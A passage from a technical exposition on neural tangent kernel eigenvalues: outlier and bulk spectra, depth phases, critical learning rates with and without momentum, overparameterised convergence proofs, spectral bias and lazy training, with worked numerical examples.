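| 2 | 5 | 0.156 N |
| 3 | 7 | 0, to order N |
| 4 | 9 | 0.010 N |

The constant vector still has the largest eigenvalue, but it is only 1.5 times the next one, regardless of the number of examples. The eigenvalues at odd frequencies of 3 and above are zero because the network has no biases. Adding biases to the first layer makes them positive.

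For one hidden ReLU layer, Murray and colleagues recover the known result that the eigenvalue at high frequency k falls like k^(−M₀). On the ordinary sphere, where M₀ = 3, doubling the frequency therefore makes learning about eight times slower. If we rank the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, the n-th falls like n^(−M₀/(M₀−1)), because the number of harmonics up to frequency k grows like k^(M₀−1). For tanh, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k.

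The theory is weaker for real data, which do not cover a sphere uniformly. Murray and colleagues bound the eigenvalue decay for arbitrary points on a sphere, but when the coefficients cₚ follow a power law, the bound requires them to fall faster than p^(−r−1), where r is the rank of the data. The coefficients of the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel fall like p^(−3/2), which is too slow for any dataset, so the bound does not apply to this kernel.

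### The bulk at finite width

The calculations above assume infinite width. A finite network computes the hidden activations of N examples with M random units, and the resulting sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues further. This noise disappears if N/M tends to zero, but remains if N and M grow in proportion.

Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the bulk for networks of any fixed depth in which N, M and M₀ grow in proportion. Let Gˡ be the N-by-N matrix of inner products between the activations of layer l on different examples, divided by the width of the layer, with G⁰ for the inputs. Their networks have no biases, and they scale φ so that φ(g) has mean 0 and variance 1 for a standard Gaussian g. In the limit, the eigenvalues of Θ have the same distribution as those of

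rI + Σₗ s^(L−1−l) Gˡ,  s = (E[φ′(g)])²

where l runs from 0 to L − 1. The constant r depends on φ and the depth.

The multiple of the identity appears for the same reason as in the linearised ReLU kernel. Each layer contributes the product of a forward overlap and a backward overlap. The backward overlap is close to a power of s for two different examples and larger for an example with itself. This excess is the same for every example, so it adds a multiple of the identity to the kernel.

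A recursion gives the spectrum of each Gˡ from that of the layer below. It first replaces each eigenvalue λ with (1 − s) + sλ, which moves it closer to 1. It then applies the Marchenko–Pastur map, which converts the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix into those we would observe in a finite sample. The sample here consists of the hidden units, and the spread depends on N/M. If s is zero, the spectrum does not depend on the inputs, and the bulk of Θ is a shifted Marchenko–Pastur law.

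The predicted bulk matched a simulation with 3,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and five hidden layers of 6,000 units, with an arctangent activation. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and hidden layers of 10,000 units, the NTK prediction matched only after Fan and Wang removed the ten leading principal components from the images, though the prediction for the last hidden layer matched even with them left in. The theorem requires nearly perpendicular inputs, and inputs that share strong components are not nearly perpendicular. So structure in the data can distort the bulk as well as add outliers.

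The theorem also does not cover the outlier caused by the mean. It assumes centred networks and bounds the largest eigenvalue of Θ by a constant. ReLU fails two of the theorem's conditions because it has a positive mean and a kink.

For larger datasets, *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer where N grows in proportion to M₀M, the number of hidden weights. The width M also grows in proportion to M₀, so N is of order M², comparable to the number of parameters. Each row of the Jacobian then has roughly N entries, and the sampling noise comes from the examples instead of the hidden units. The bulk is the Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio N/(M₀M), applied to a fixed distribution that depends on φ′, the output weights and M/M₀.

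Benigni and Paquette describe the contribution of the hidden weights as a plain shift when N is only proportional to M₀. By Fan and Wang's formula, this is true only if φ′ has mean zero, because otherwise the contribution also includes a multiple of XXᵀ/M₀. In the quadratic scaling, this term has at most M₀ non-zero eigenvalues, a vanishing fraction of N, and each is large because N is much larger than M₀. The output weights add at most M more large eigenvalues. The number of outliers therefore grows like √N, and they form what Benigni and Paquette call a "mini-bulk", which they do not analyse. Their theorem requires φ′ to be continuous, so it does not cover ReLU.

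### The smallest eigenvalue

Neither theorem determines the smallest eigenvalue, because a single eigenvalue has no weight in the limiting distribution. Fan and Wang caution that the smallest and largest eigenvalues need not converge to the edges of the predicted bulk. Yet many proofs that gradient descent converges rely on a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue.

Any two examples give an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Θ. Let v be the vector with 1/√2 at one example, −1/√2 at the other and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed vᵀΘv, which is the diagonal entry minus the off-diagonal entry for the pair. In the ReLU network, this difference is about 2ε/π when the angle ε between the inputs is small. A single pair of inputs one degree apart therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to about 0.012, compared with 1.36 for random inputs in high dimension.

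On the ordinary sphere, the closest two of N random points are typically separated by an angle of order 1/N, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order 1/N. The largest eigenvalue is N, so the condition number grows at least as fast as N². In high dimension, random inputs stay nearly perpendicular and this problem does not arise.

Lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue are harder to prove. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar (2021) proved tight bounds for deep ReLU networks, both at infinite width and for finite networks in which at least one layer has roughly N units. For high-dimensional data, the smallest eigenvalue is of the same order as the diagonal entries, which agrees with the 1.36 above. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) removed the assumptions about the distribution and dimension of the data. Their bounds depend on how far apart the inputs are, and hold even if the dimension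 stays fixed as N grows.

### Order and chaos

Depth can shrink the smallest eigenvalue even for well-separated inputs, because the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. The change depends mainly on one number,

χ₁ = σ² E[φ′(g)²]

where g has the variance q* at which the units' values settle in deep layers. In the backward recursion, χ₁ is the factor by which the squared gradient changes per layer. It also determines whether a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks on the way up.

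If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even very similar inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. The critical line, χ₁ = 1, separates the phases. Larger weights push a tanh network towards chaos, and larger biases push it towards order.

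We can calculate the kernel in each phase from the sums for a and b. On the diagonal, the forward variance is q* in every layer and the backward overlap is a power of χ₁, so a = q*(1 + χ₁ + … + χ₁^(L−1)). Xiao and colleagues derived the following limits for tanh and similar activation functions:

| Phase | Diagonal a | Off-diagonal b | Outlier divided by the other eigenvalues | Predictions on new inputs |
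|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ₁ < 1 | tends to q*/(1 − χ₁) | tends to the same value | grows at least like N/(Lχ₁ᴸ) | still depend on the data |
| Critical, χ₁ = 1 | Lq* | about Lq*/3 | tends to (N + 2)/2 | shrink like 1/L |
| Chaotic, χ₁ > 1 | grows like χ₁ᴸ | stays finite | tends to 1 | shrink exponentially |

In the ordered phase, all the entries of Θ become equal as depth grows. The outlier approaches Nq*/(1 − χ₁) while the other eigenvalues fall exponentially, so the condition number diverges. A deep ordered network could in principle make useful predictions, but the time needed to train it grows exponentially with depth.

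In the chaotic phase, by contrast, the diagonal of Θ grows without limit with depth while the other entries stay finite, so Θ approaches a multiple of the identity. Gradient descent then fits every training example at the same rate. But the kernel entries between a new input and the training inputs also stay finite. They become negligible next to the diagonal, so fitting the training examples hardly changes the output on the new input. If the targets have mean zero, the expected prediction tends to zero.

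A good condition number is therefore not enough for a useful network. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, the networks fitted the training images perfectly but got only about 10% of the test images right, no better than guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell at roughly the depth the theory predicts.

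Pooling, which averages over all pixel positions before a convolutional network's output, raises the condition number by a factor equal to the number of positions, except in the chaotic phase. It does not change the phases themselves. On the critical line, the condition number for 6-by-6 images has (36N + 2)/2 as its limit.

*Order and Chaos* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2019) proves similar results for any inputs of equal length. The paper divides each kernel entry by the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries. In the ordered phase, the normalised entry differs from 1 by at most a constant times Lχ₁ᴸ. In the chaotic phase, it falls to zero exponentially with depth, unless the two inputs are equal or opposite.

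These results assume a twice-differentiable activation function, so ReLU needs a separate theorem. With the activation scaled to preserve variance and a bias of strength β, χ₁ is 1 − β², so any bias puts a ReLU network in the ordered phase. The effect is weak in practice, and the guaranteed rate is only χ₁^(L/2). With β = 0.1, the bound on the distance from 1 takes about 140 layers to halve. *Order and Chaos* also uses normalisation to move networks into the chaotic phase.

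### ReLU networks of moderate depth

Without biases, a ReLU network with weight variance 2/width is exactly critical, because σ² = 2 and φ′(g)² averages ½. Its limiting ratio is (N + 3)/3, rather than (N + 2)/2 as for tanh, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

For a smooth activation function on the critical line, the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks like 1/l. The backward overlap of two different examples is then multiplied by about 1 − 2/l at layer l. The product of these factors from layer l to layer L is roughly (l/L)², which averages to 1/3 over all layers, so b/a tends to 1/3. For ReLU, the gap shrinks like 1/l², the factor is 1 − 3/l and the product is (l/L)³, which averages to 1/4, so b/a tends to 1/4.

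The limit is a poor guide to ordinary depths, however. For 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, the recursions give:

| Layers L | b/a | Outlier divided by the other eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 297 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 427 |
| 12 | 0.32 | about 460 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 334 |

The ratio more than doubles between two and twelve layers, then slowly falls to its limit. The rise is consistent with experiments by Murray and colleagues, in which the dominant eigenvalue stood out more at depth 5 than at depth 2.

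### Orthogonal weights

The phases describe networks much wider than they are deep. At finite width, every Gaussian weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the distortions accumulate from layer to layer. An orthogonal weight matrix avoids this because it rotates its input and rescales all directions equally. With suitable activation functions, orthogonal weights can bring a deep network close to dynamical isometry, where all singular values of the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs equal 1.

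*The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (Hayase and Karakida, 2020) calculates the Fisher spectrum of such a network for a single input, with as many outputs as hidden units. Each layer adds to the kernel a matrix that describes how that layer's weights affect the outputs. Under dynamical isometry, each of these matrices is close to the same multiple of the identity, so their sum over L layers is close to L times that multiple. The non-zero eigenvalues therefore concentrate at the maximum, which grows in proportion to depth.

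The suitable learning rate therefore depends on the depth L. In experiments where the network saw one new example at a time, it was proportional to 1/L, as the theory predicts. The outlier eigenvalue from the mean reflects a pattern across examples, so a calculation with a single input cannot show it. Hayase and Karakida report similar spectra for a small number of inputs, but only from experiments.

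*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) considers many inputs at the end of the critical line where the bias variance is zero. For tanh or sine, this point has σ² = 1. There, the variance of the units' values falls like 1/(Al) with the layer number l, where A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh, instead of settling at a positive q*. Because the values become small, the activation function acts almost linearly in deep layers, and the correlation between two inputs tends to a limit that still depends on the inputs. In the ordered and chaotic phases, and on the rest of the critical line, that dependence disappears with depth.

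The forward overlap of two inputs at layer l is then close to their limiting correlation divided by A·l, and the backward overlap is close to l/L. The layer number cancels in the product, so each of the L layers contributes the same amount, and the sum is the limiting correlation divided by A. Very deep networks therefore have a kernel proportional to the matrix of correlations at the output. Clusters in the data also appear in the kernel, while uncorrelated inputs of equal length make this matrix the identity, which has no outlier.

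Combette and colleagues find that dynamical isometry fails at this point, even with orthogonal weights, because the average squared singular value shrinks like 1/L. Hayase and Karakida instead assume that the activations have the same variance in every layer. This is also why their eigenvalues grow with depth, while those of Combette and colleagues approach a constant.

Orthogonal weights reduce the fluctuations at finite width. With Gaussian weights, the relative error in the correlations grows like √(L/M), so the infinite-width prediction fails once the depth L is comparable to the width M. With orthogonal weights, the error is of order 1/√M at any depth. In sine networks of width 256, the kernel's spectrum was stable from 8 to 256 layers with orthogonal weights, but fluctuated strongly with Gaussian ones. The advantage may be smaller for a network with one output, where the Gaussian kernel's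 spectrum was still close to the prediction at 128 layers. Combette and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the layers.

The theory applies only to bounded activation functions whose second derivative is zero at zero, such as tanh and sine, so it does not cover ReLU. When Combette and colleagues added ½ sin² to the sine, the correlations collapsed with depth, whatever their initial values.

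Their experiments also leave out biases entirely, because a bias that starts at zero still has a gradient. In their parameterisation, a trainable bias in layer l adds its backward overlap, about l/L, to every entry of the kernel. These contributions sum to about L/2 over all layers, so training the biases would bring back an outlier of about NL/2, which grows with both depth and the number of examples.

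## How do the outliers limit gradient descent?

Under gradient flow, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so a large eigenvalue only speeds up training. Gradient descent takes finite steps and uses the same learning rate for every eigenvector. A learning rate high enough to make fast progress along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues overshoots along those with large ones. The outliers therefore limit the learning rate, and the smaller eigenvalues determine how long training takes at that rate.

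### The critical learning rate

Suppose again that Θ is constant. One step of gradient descent changes the outputs by (η/N)Θ(y − f), so the share eᵢ of the error along the eigenvector vᵢ follows

eᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ηλᵢ/N) eᵢ(t),  and so  eᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ/N)ᵗ eᵢ(0)

When ηλᵢ/N is small, this is close to the exponential decay of gradient flow. When ηλᵢ/N equals 1, the share vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the target, so the share changes sign every time but still shrinks. Above 2, the share grows. Every share shrinks only if η is below the critical learning rate, 2N/λmax(Θ), which equals 2/λmax(F).

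Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer and 1,000 uncorrelated examples, in the NTK parameterisation. The ratio λᵢ/N is 0.640 for the constant vector and 0.00336 for the other 999 eigenvectors, so the critical rate is 3.13. The last column of the table gives the number of steps until every component of the error is below 1% of its initial size:

| Learning rate | Factor per step, constant component | Factor per step, all others | Steps to 1% |
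|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (10% of critical) | 0.8 | 0.9989 | 4,380 |
| 1.56 (50%) | 0 | 0.9947 | 870 |
| 3.11 (99.5%) | −0.9895 | 0.9895 | 440 |
| 3.28 (105%) | −1.1 | 0.9890 | never |

At half the critical learning rate, the constant component vanishes in one step. All the other components shrink by only 1/190 per step and need about 870 steps to fall to 1% of their initial size.

According to Karakida and colleagues, LeCun and co-authors recommended half the critical rate in their 1998 guide as the fastest choice near a minimum. That rate is the fastest along the top eigenvector, but the best fixed rate for the slowest component is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of F, which here is only 0.5% below the critical rate. This higher rate halves the number of steps but leaves almost no margin for error.

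Even at the best fixed learning rate, the number of steps gradient descent needs is proportional to the condition number, which in this network grows with the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the condition number is 1,894, and gradient descent at half the critical learning rate takes about 8,700 steps.

Depth affects the critical rate and the condition number differently. Xiao and colleagues derived that, as depth L increases, the critical rate stays roughly constant in the ordered phase, falls as 1/L on the critical line and falls exponentially in the chaotic phase. But the number of training steps depends on the condition number, so deep networks train slowly in the ordered phase and quickly in the chaotic phase.

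### A direction with little to learn

The outlier limits the learning rate even if the labels have no component along its eigenvector. If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, their average is zero, so they have no component along the constant vector. With ten equally common classes and targets of 0 and 1, the constant component makes up only 10% of the targets' squared length.

A random network starts with an error in this direction. In the ReLU example, the initial outputs have variance 2 and covariance 2/π, so on average about 32% of their squared length lies along the constant vector. Gradient descent at half the critical rate removes this shared offset in the first step, but the learning rate must still stay low for the rest of training.

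Raising the learning rate after that first step would not work, because any small error along the constant vector would grow again. At 1.5 times the critical rate, each step multiplies this error by −2. If the kernel stayed constant, a rounding error of one part in ten million would exceed 1 after 24 steps, although in a real network the kernel may change first.

Without the outlier, the critical learning rate would rise from 3.13 to 595. The other 999 eigenvalues are all equal in this idealised kernel, so one step at half that rate would remove the whole error. This potential gain motivates normalisation and preconditioning.

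### The limit with momentum

Many training runs add momentum, which repeats a fraction μ of the previous step:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) − η∇E + μ(θ(t) − θ(t − 1))

Karakida and colleagues state that gradient descent with momentum μ can converge to a minimum with zero error only if the learning rate η is below 2(1 + μ)/λmax(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix. With the common choice μ = 0.9, this limit is 1.9 times the limit without momentum.

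We can check the formula near the minimum θ*, where the gradient is F(θ − θ*). Let Δ be the component of θ − θ* along an eigenvector of F, now with eigenvalue λ. Then

Δ(t + 1) = (1 + μ − ηλ) Δ(t) − μ Δ(t − 1)

The solutions are combinations of powers zᵗ, where z solves z² − (1 + μ − ηλ)z + μ = 0. The component decays to zero if both roots have magnitude below 1. The product of the roots is μ, so a complex pair has magnitude √μ < 1 and is stable. As η grows, instability begins when a real root reaches −1, and substituting z = −1 gives ηλ = 2(1 + μ). The formula is therefore correct for 0 ≤ μ < 1.

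The published proof omits the factor ½ when it expands the loss around the minimum as dθᵀF dθ. This would halve the limit, but the update that follows uses the correct gradient, so the result is unaffected. The formula also does not cover eigenvectors of F with eigenvalue zero. Along these eigenvectors, one root is exactly 1, so the parameters need not return to θ*, but the remaining displacement does not change the outputs to first order.

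Momentum also speeds up the slow components. In the ReLU example with μ = 0.9 and η at half the new limit, all the roots are complex, so every component is multiplied by about 0.95 per step on average. The error falls to 1% in about 90 steps instead of 870. The outlier still limits η, but it slows training much less.

### Experiments on width and learning rate

In the standard parameterisation, the outlier of F grows in proportion to the width M, so the critical learning rate should fall as 1/M. Karakida and colleagues tested this in 2018 on four-layer tanh, ReLU and linear networks with ten outputs, squared loss and momentum 0.9. They trained networks over a grid of widths and learning rates, averaged the final loss over five runs, and counted a loss above 1,000 as divergence. They calculated the predicted critical rate from the initial weight and bias variances alone.

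The first test trained networks on 100 Gaussian inputs for 100 steps of full-batch gradient descent. A random network of the same architecture generated the targets, so a minimum with zero error and the assumed variances exists, as the theory requires. At all widths, training diverged at learning rates above the predicted limit. Narrow networks also diverged at some rates below it, but the range of these rates shrank as the width increased.

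The formula gives a necessary condition for convergence, so divergence below the line does not contradict it. The likely explanation is finite width. The theory assigns all ten outliers the same value, but in a narrow network they differ, and the largest one sets the limit. Averaging the loss over five runs may add to the effect, since one diverging run can push the average above 1,000.

Karakida and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 500 images and one pass through the data, which is again 100 steps for 50,000 images. The predicted line again separated convergence from divergence well, even though real images are correlated and the trained weights may not have the variances the theory assumes. They suggest that the weights of wide networks change so little during training that the initial variances still give good predictions.

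An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the scaling of the maximum learning rate with 1/λmax better than it supports the predicted constant of 2. They trained fully connected networks of depth 10 with different weight variances, which changed λmax over a wide range, and set the learning rate to various multiples of 2/λmax. Training failed when the multiple exceeded 2. They describe this as the predicted result, but their formula puts the limit at 1. A different factor of 2 in the definition of the loss could explain the discrepancy, or the networks may have moved to regions of lower curvature when the rate was too high.

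### Guarantees based on the smallest eigenvalue

The analysis so far assumes that Θ is constant. A proof that gradient descent fits the training data must also show that the kernel of a finite network stays close enough to its initial value. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) gave such a proof for a network with one hidden ReLU layer in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They train only the hidden weights, fix the output weights at +1 or −1, and assume that all inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel. Under these assumptions, the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the infinite-width kernel of the hidden weights is positive.

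The proof has to break a circle. The error shrinks quickly only if the kernel stays close to its starting value, but the kernel stays there only if the weights stop moving soon, which requires the error to shrink quickly. Du and colleagues break it in four steps:

1. In a wide network, the initial kernel is close to its limit, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ₀.
2. The kernel depends on the hidden weights only through which units are active on which inputs. If every unit's weight vector moves by less than a distance of order λ₀/N², few units switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀.
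3. As long as it does, the error shrinks exponentially, so the total movement of each weight vector is at most of order N/(√M λ₀).
4. If M is at least of order N⁶/λ₀⁴, the movement in step 3 is smaller than the distance allowed in step 2, so the kernel never leaves the safe region.

The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue because the proof makes no assumption about the direction of the error. For an error vector e, eᵀΘe can be as small as λmin‖e‖², with equality when the whole error lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. A guarantee for all labels must cover this case. By the theorem, when the loss is averaged over examples, each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/(2N), for learning rates up to order λ₀/N.

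The large eigenvalues affect the proof's guarantee through the learning rate. To control overshooting, the proof bounds the largest eigenvalue by N, which is the right order of magnitude if there is an outlier. It then requires a learning rate smaller than the critical one by another factor of order λ₀/N, so the guaranteed number of steps is of order N²/λ₀², roughly the square of the condition number. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) lists a later result that reduces this to N/λ₀.

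For 1,000 perpendicular inputs, the limiting kernel of the hidden weights is half the identity, so λ₀ = ½, its largest possible value. In the infinite-width limit, a single step at the right learning rate would fit every example. But the guarantee gives an upper bound of four million steps and requires more than 10¹⁹ hidden units, ignoring constants and a logarithm of the target accuracy.

Later work reduced the width much more than the number of steps. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, initialise the hidden units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that the initial output is exactly zero. They compare their result with that of Du and colleagues and with a 2019 result by Song and Yang. The last column of this table again leaves out constants:

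| Proof, for one hidden ReLU layer | Width | Steps | Width for N = 1,000 and λ₀ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | N⁶/λ₀⁴ | N²/λ₀² | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Song and Yang | N⁴/λ₀⁴ | N²/λ₀² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | N²/λ₀² | N²/λ₀² | 4 × 10⁶ |

Deep networks need even larger widths in theory. Zou and Gu reduced the requirement for deep ReLU networks from order N²⁴ to order N⁸, with further factors for the depth and the distance between the two closest inputs. For certain data distributions, *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reduces it to one layer of width N³, and the other hidden layers can be much narrower.

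These widths also depend on the smallest eigenvalue, whose size many of the proofs don't determine. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) notes that much of this work assumes or proves only that this eigenvalue is positive.

Proofs for classification with logistic loss can avoid relying on the smallest eigenvalue, because the network only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. Munteanu and colleagues prove that a width of order (log N)/γ² suffices, where the margin γ measures how well the kernel's features separate the two classes. However, the guaranteed loss falls only about as fast as 1/t instead of exponentially. An earlier proof by Ji and Telgarsky uses the fact that scaling the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network scales its output by the same factor. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep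 ReLU Classification* (2025) notes that deep networks lack this property.

### How the labels affect training speed

A single pair of similar inputs can make the guaranteed convergence rate very slow. In the ReLU example, a pair one degree apart lowers the smallest eigenvalue to about 0.012. With 1,000 examples and half the critical learning rate, the error along that eigenvector would take about 250,000 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value. But the error along this eigenvector is essentially the error in the difference between the two outputs. If both inputs have the same label, that error is almost zero from the start, so the slow rate hardly affects the loss.

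Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, included the labels in the calculation. They use the network of Du and colleagues with very small initial weights, so that the initial error is almost exactly the label vector y. With an averaged loss, their theorem gives

‖y − f(t)‖² ≈ Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ/N)²ᵗ (vᵢᵀy)²

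The formula estimates the error, while the earlier theorem gave only an upper bound. But the formula's proof still requires a width that grows like 1/λ₀⁴ and the same small learning rate.

To test the idea, they took images from two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and compared three sets of labels. The true labels had large components along the top eigenvectors, and the network fitted them fastest. Random labels had roughly equal components along all eigenvectors, and training was slower. When they used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, training was extremely slow. This explains an observation by Zhang and co-authors that networks can fit random labels perfectly but take longer than with true labels.

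If some labels are wrong, gradient descent tends to fit the correct ones first. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports that correct labels align much better than wrong ones with the eigenvectors of JJᵀ that have large eigenvalues. Stopping early can therefore keep a network from fitting many of the wrong labels.

### Spectral bias

Neural networks usually learn the smooth, slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Researchers call this spectral bias or the frequency principle. For a constant kernel, it follows from the eigenvalues. Given the ReLU network's eigenvalues on the ordinary sphere, gradient descent at half the critical learning rate removes the constant part of the error in one step. The part at frequency 1 takes about 5 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size, the part at frequency 2 about 28, and the part at frequency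 4 about 440.

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies first, requires the eigenvalues below the outlier to decrease with frequency, as they do for inputs on a sphere. When the outlier is the only eigenvalue that differs, as in the idealised kernel for uncorrelated inputs, the network learns the constant first and everything else at the same speed. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so it determines how many steps the sequence takes.

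### A loss curve from the whole spectrum

The formula of Arora and colleagues requires the component of the labels along every eigenvector. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, propose a simple rule for these components. With r = f − y for the error, they find

(vᵢᵀy)² ∝ λᵢ²  and  (vᵢᵀr)² ∝ λᵢ

for most of the spectrum, excluding the top few eigenvalues. If the rule for r holds at the start of training, we can substitute it into the decay law. The loss is then proportional to

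Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ/N)²ᵗ λᵢ = tr[(I − ηΘ/N)²ᵗ Θ]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. (Marreddy and Liu write this as tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗK], because they call the kernel K and their loss is a sum instead of an average.) The smallest eigenvalues now have little effect on the predicted loss, because each is weighted by its own size.

They measured both relationships on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 512. They computed the kernel on batches of 100 images, because small eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately on larger sets, and averaged over 500 batches. The squared components grew roughly with the square of the eigenvalue for the labels and roughly in proportion to the eigenvalue for the error. Both relationships persisted during training, and they found similar results on four other image datasets. The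 measurements do not show whether the relationships hold for the much smaller eigenvalues of the kernel on the full dataset.

A test of the predicted loss curve used 1,000 images and 200 steps of full-batch gradient descent. The trace formula, computed from the initial kernel, closely followed the measured loss on CIFAR-10 and the other datasets. The classical bound, which uses the smallest eigenvalue, stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly. Since 200 steps cover only the early part of training, the test gives little evidence about how well the formula describes the slowest components.

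### The two-point proof

Marreddy and Liu explain the exponent 2 using two unit-length inputs separated by a small angle ε. They assume that the labels y₁ and y₂ differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. Dividing the infinite-width ReLU kernel by its diagonal entry gives a matrix with rows (1, cos φ) and (cos φ, 1), where φ is the angle between the two parameter gradients. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ.

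The smaller eigenvalue λ is approximately ε/(2π) times the number of hidden layers. The squared label component along its eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)²/2, which is at most of order ε², and therefore at most of order λ². A second theorem extends this to larger datasets that contain a close pair. The kernel then has an eigenvector that is mainly the difference between the two inputs, with an eigenvalue of order ε and a squared label component of order ε² or less.

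This supports the exponent 2 less strongly than Marreddy and Liu suggest. It gives only an upper bound, and the label component is zero if the two labels are equal. It also describes how one eigenvalue and its label component change as two inputs approach each other, while the measurements compare different eigenvalues of the same dataset. The extension treats the other inputs as fixed, and its constants can become very large if some of those inputs are also close to each other.

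The loss curve depends on the error having an exponent of 1, which is an empirical finding that they have not proved. They argue informally that the initial network should also give similar outputs for similar inputs. But the two-point argument would then give an exponent of 2 for the error as well, since the difference between two such functions has the same property.

### What the theorem assumes

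The convergence theorem assumes that (vᵢᵀr)² is nearly proportional to λᵢ for every eigenvalue at the start of training, but the measured values for the top few deviate from this. In the idealised ReLU network with 1,000 examples, the outlier accounts for 97% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the rule for the labels included the outlier, 97% of the labels' squared length would lie along the constant vector, which is impossible for labels that average to zero.

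The convergence rate in the theorem does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, but the required width still does. For a network with H hidden layers, the width grows like λmin^−(6H+4), or λmin⁻³⁴ for five hidden layers. The proof also assumes a smooth network, which excludes the ReLU networks in the experiments. The outlier still limits the learning rate, which can be at most half the inverse of the largest curvature, a quarter of the critical rate.

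Marreddy and Liu also bound the number of steps under the additional assumption that the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−q) with q > 1. The loss then reaches a target ε′ within order (1/η) (1/ε′)^(q/(q−1)) log(1/ε′) steps. For q = 2, this is about 1/ε′² regardless of the number of examples N, while the classical bound grows like N². The assumption requires the sum of the eigenvalues to stay bounded as N grows. The eigenvalues of Θ sum to Na, so the result makes sense for Θ/N and the average loss.

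The improvement depends on how unequal the eigenvalues below the outlier are. In the idealised ReLU network they are all equal, so the trace formula predicts that the first step at half the critical rate reduces the loss by about 17%, and that the loss then decays as slowly as in the classical calculation. On real images, the eigenvalues fall steeply, and the labels lie mostly along the eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. The loss can then fall quickly even if the condition number is very large, although the small part of the error along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues remains for a very long time.

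## When does training stay lazy, and how does the largest eigenvalue bound it?

The step counts in the previous section hold only while Θ stays almost constant. This happens in lazy training, where the parameters can fit the data by moving so little that the Jacobian J hardly changes. The largest eigenvalue limits this regime by setting a critical learning rate, above which even a very wide network leaves it. Many practical networks also leave it at lower learning rates, because their curvature grows during training until it reaches the critical value.

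### How far the parameters have to move

A parameter step changes the outputs, to first order, by at most its own length times ‖J‖, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Removing an error of length ‖y − f‖ therefore takes a step of length at least ‖y − f‖/‖J‖. If J changes by at most ‖∇²f‖ per unit of distance, its relative change over that step is about

‖y − f‖ ‖∇²f‖ / ‖J‖²

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) derived this ratio in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* by comparing how much one gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes J. If the ratio is far below 1, the loss can fall a lot before J changes noticeably, and training is lazy. Multiplying the outputs by a constant α multiplies both J and ∇²f by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α, provided the initial error does not grow with α.

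Even a model with a single parameter, and so no width, becomes as lazy as we like when its output scale α is large enough. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a target of 3. The kernel is (2αw)² = 4α²w². With α = 1, w has to reach 2, so the kernel quadruples. With α = 100, w² only has to reach 1.03, so the kernel grows by 3%.

Chizat and colleagues proved the same for any smooth model whose initial output is zero. Over a fixed training time, the parameters move by a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of those of the linearised model. (They divide the loss by α² so that the speed of training stays comparable.)

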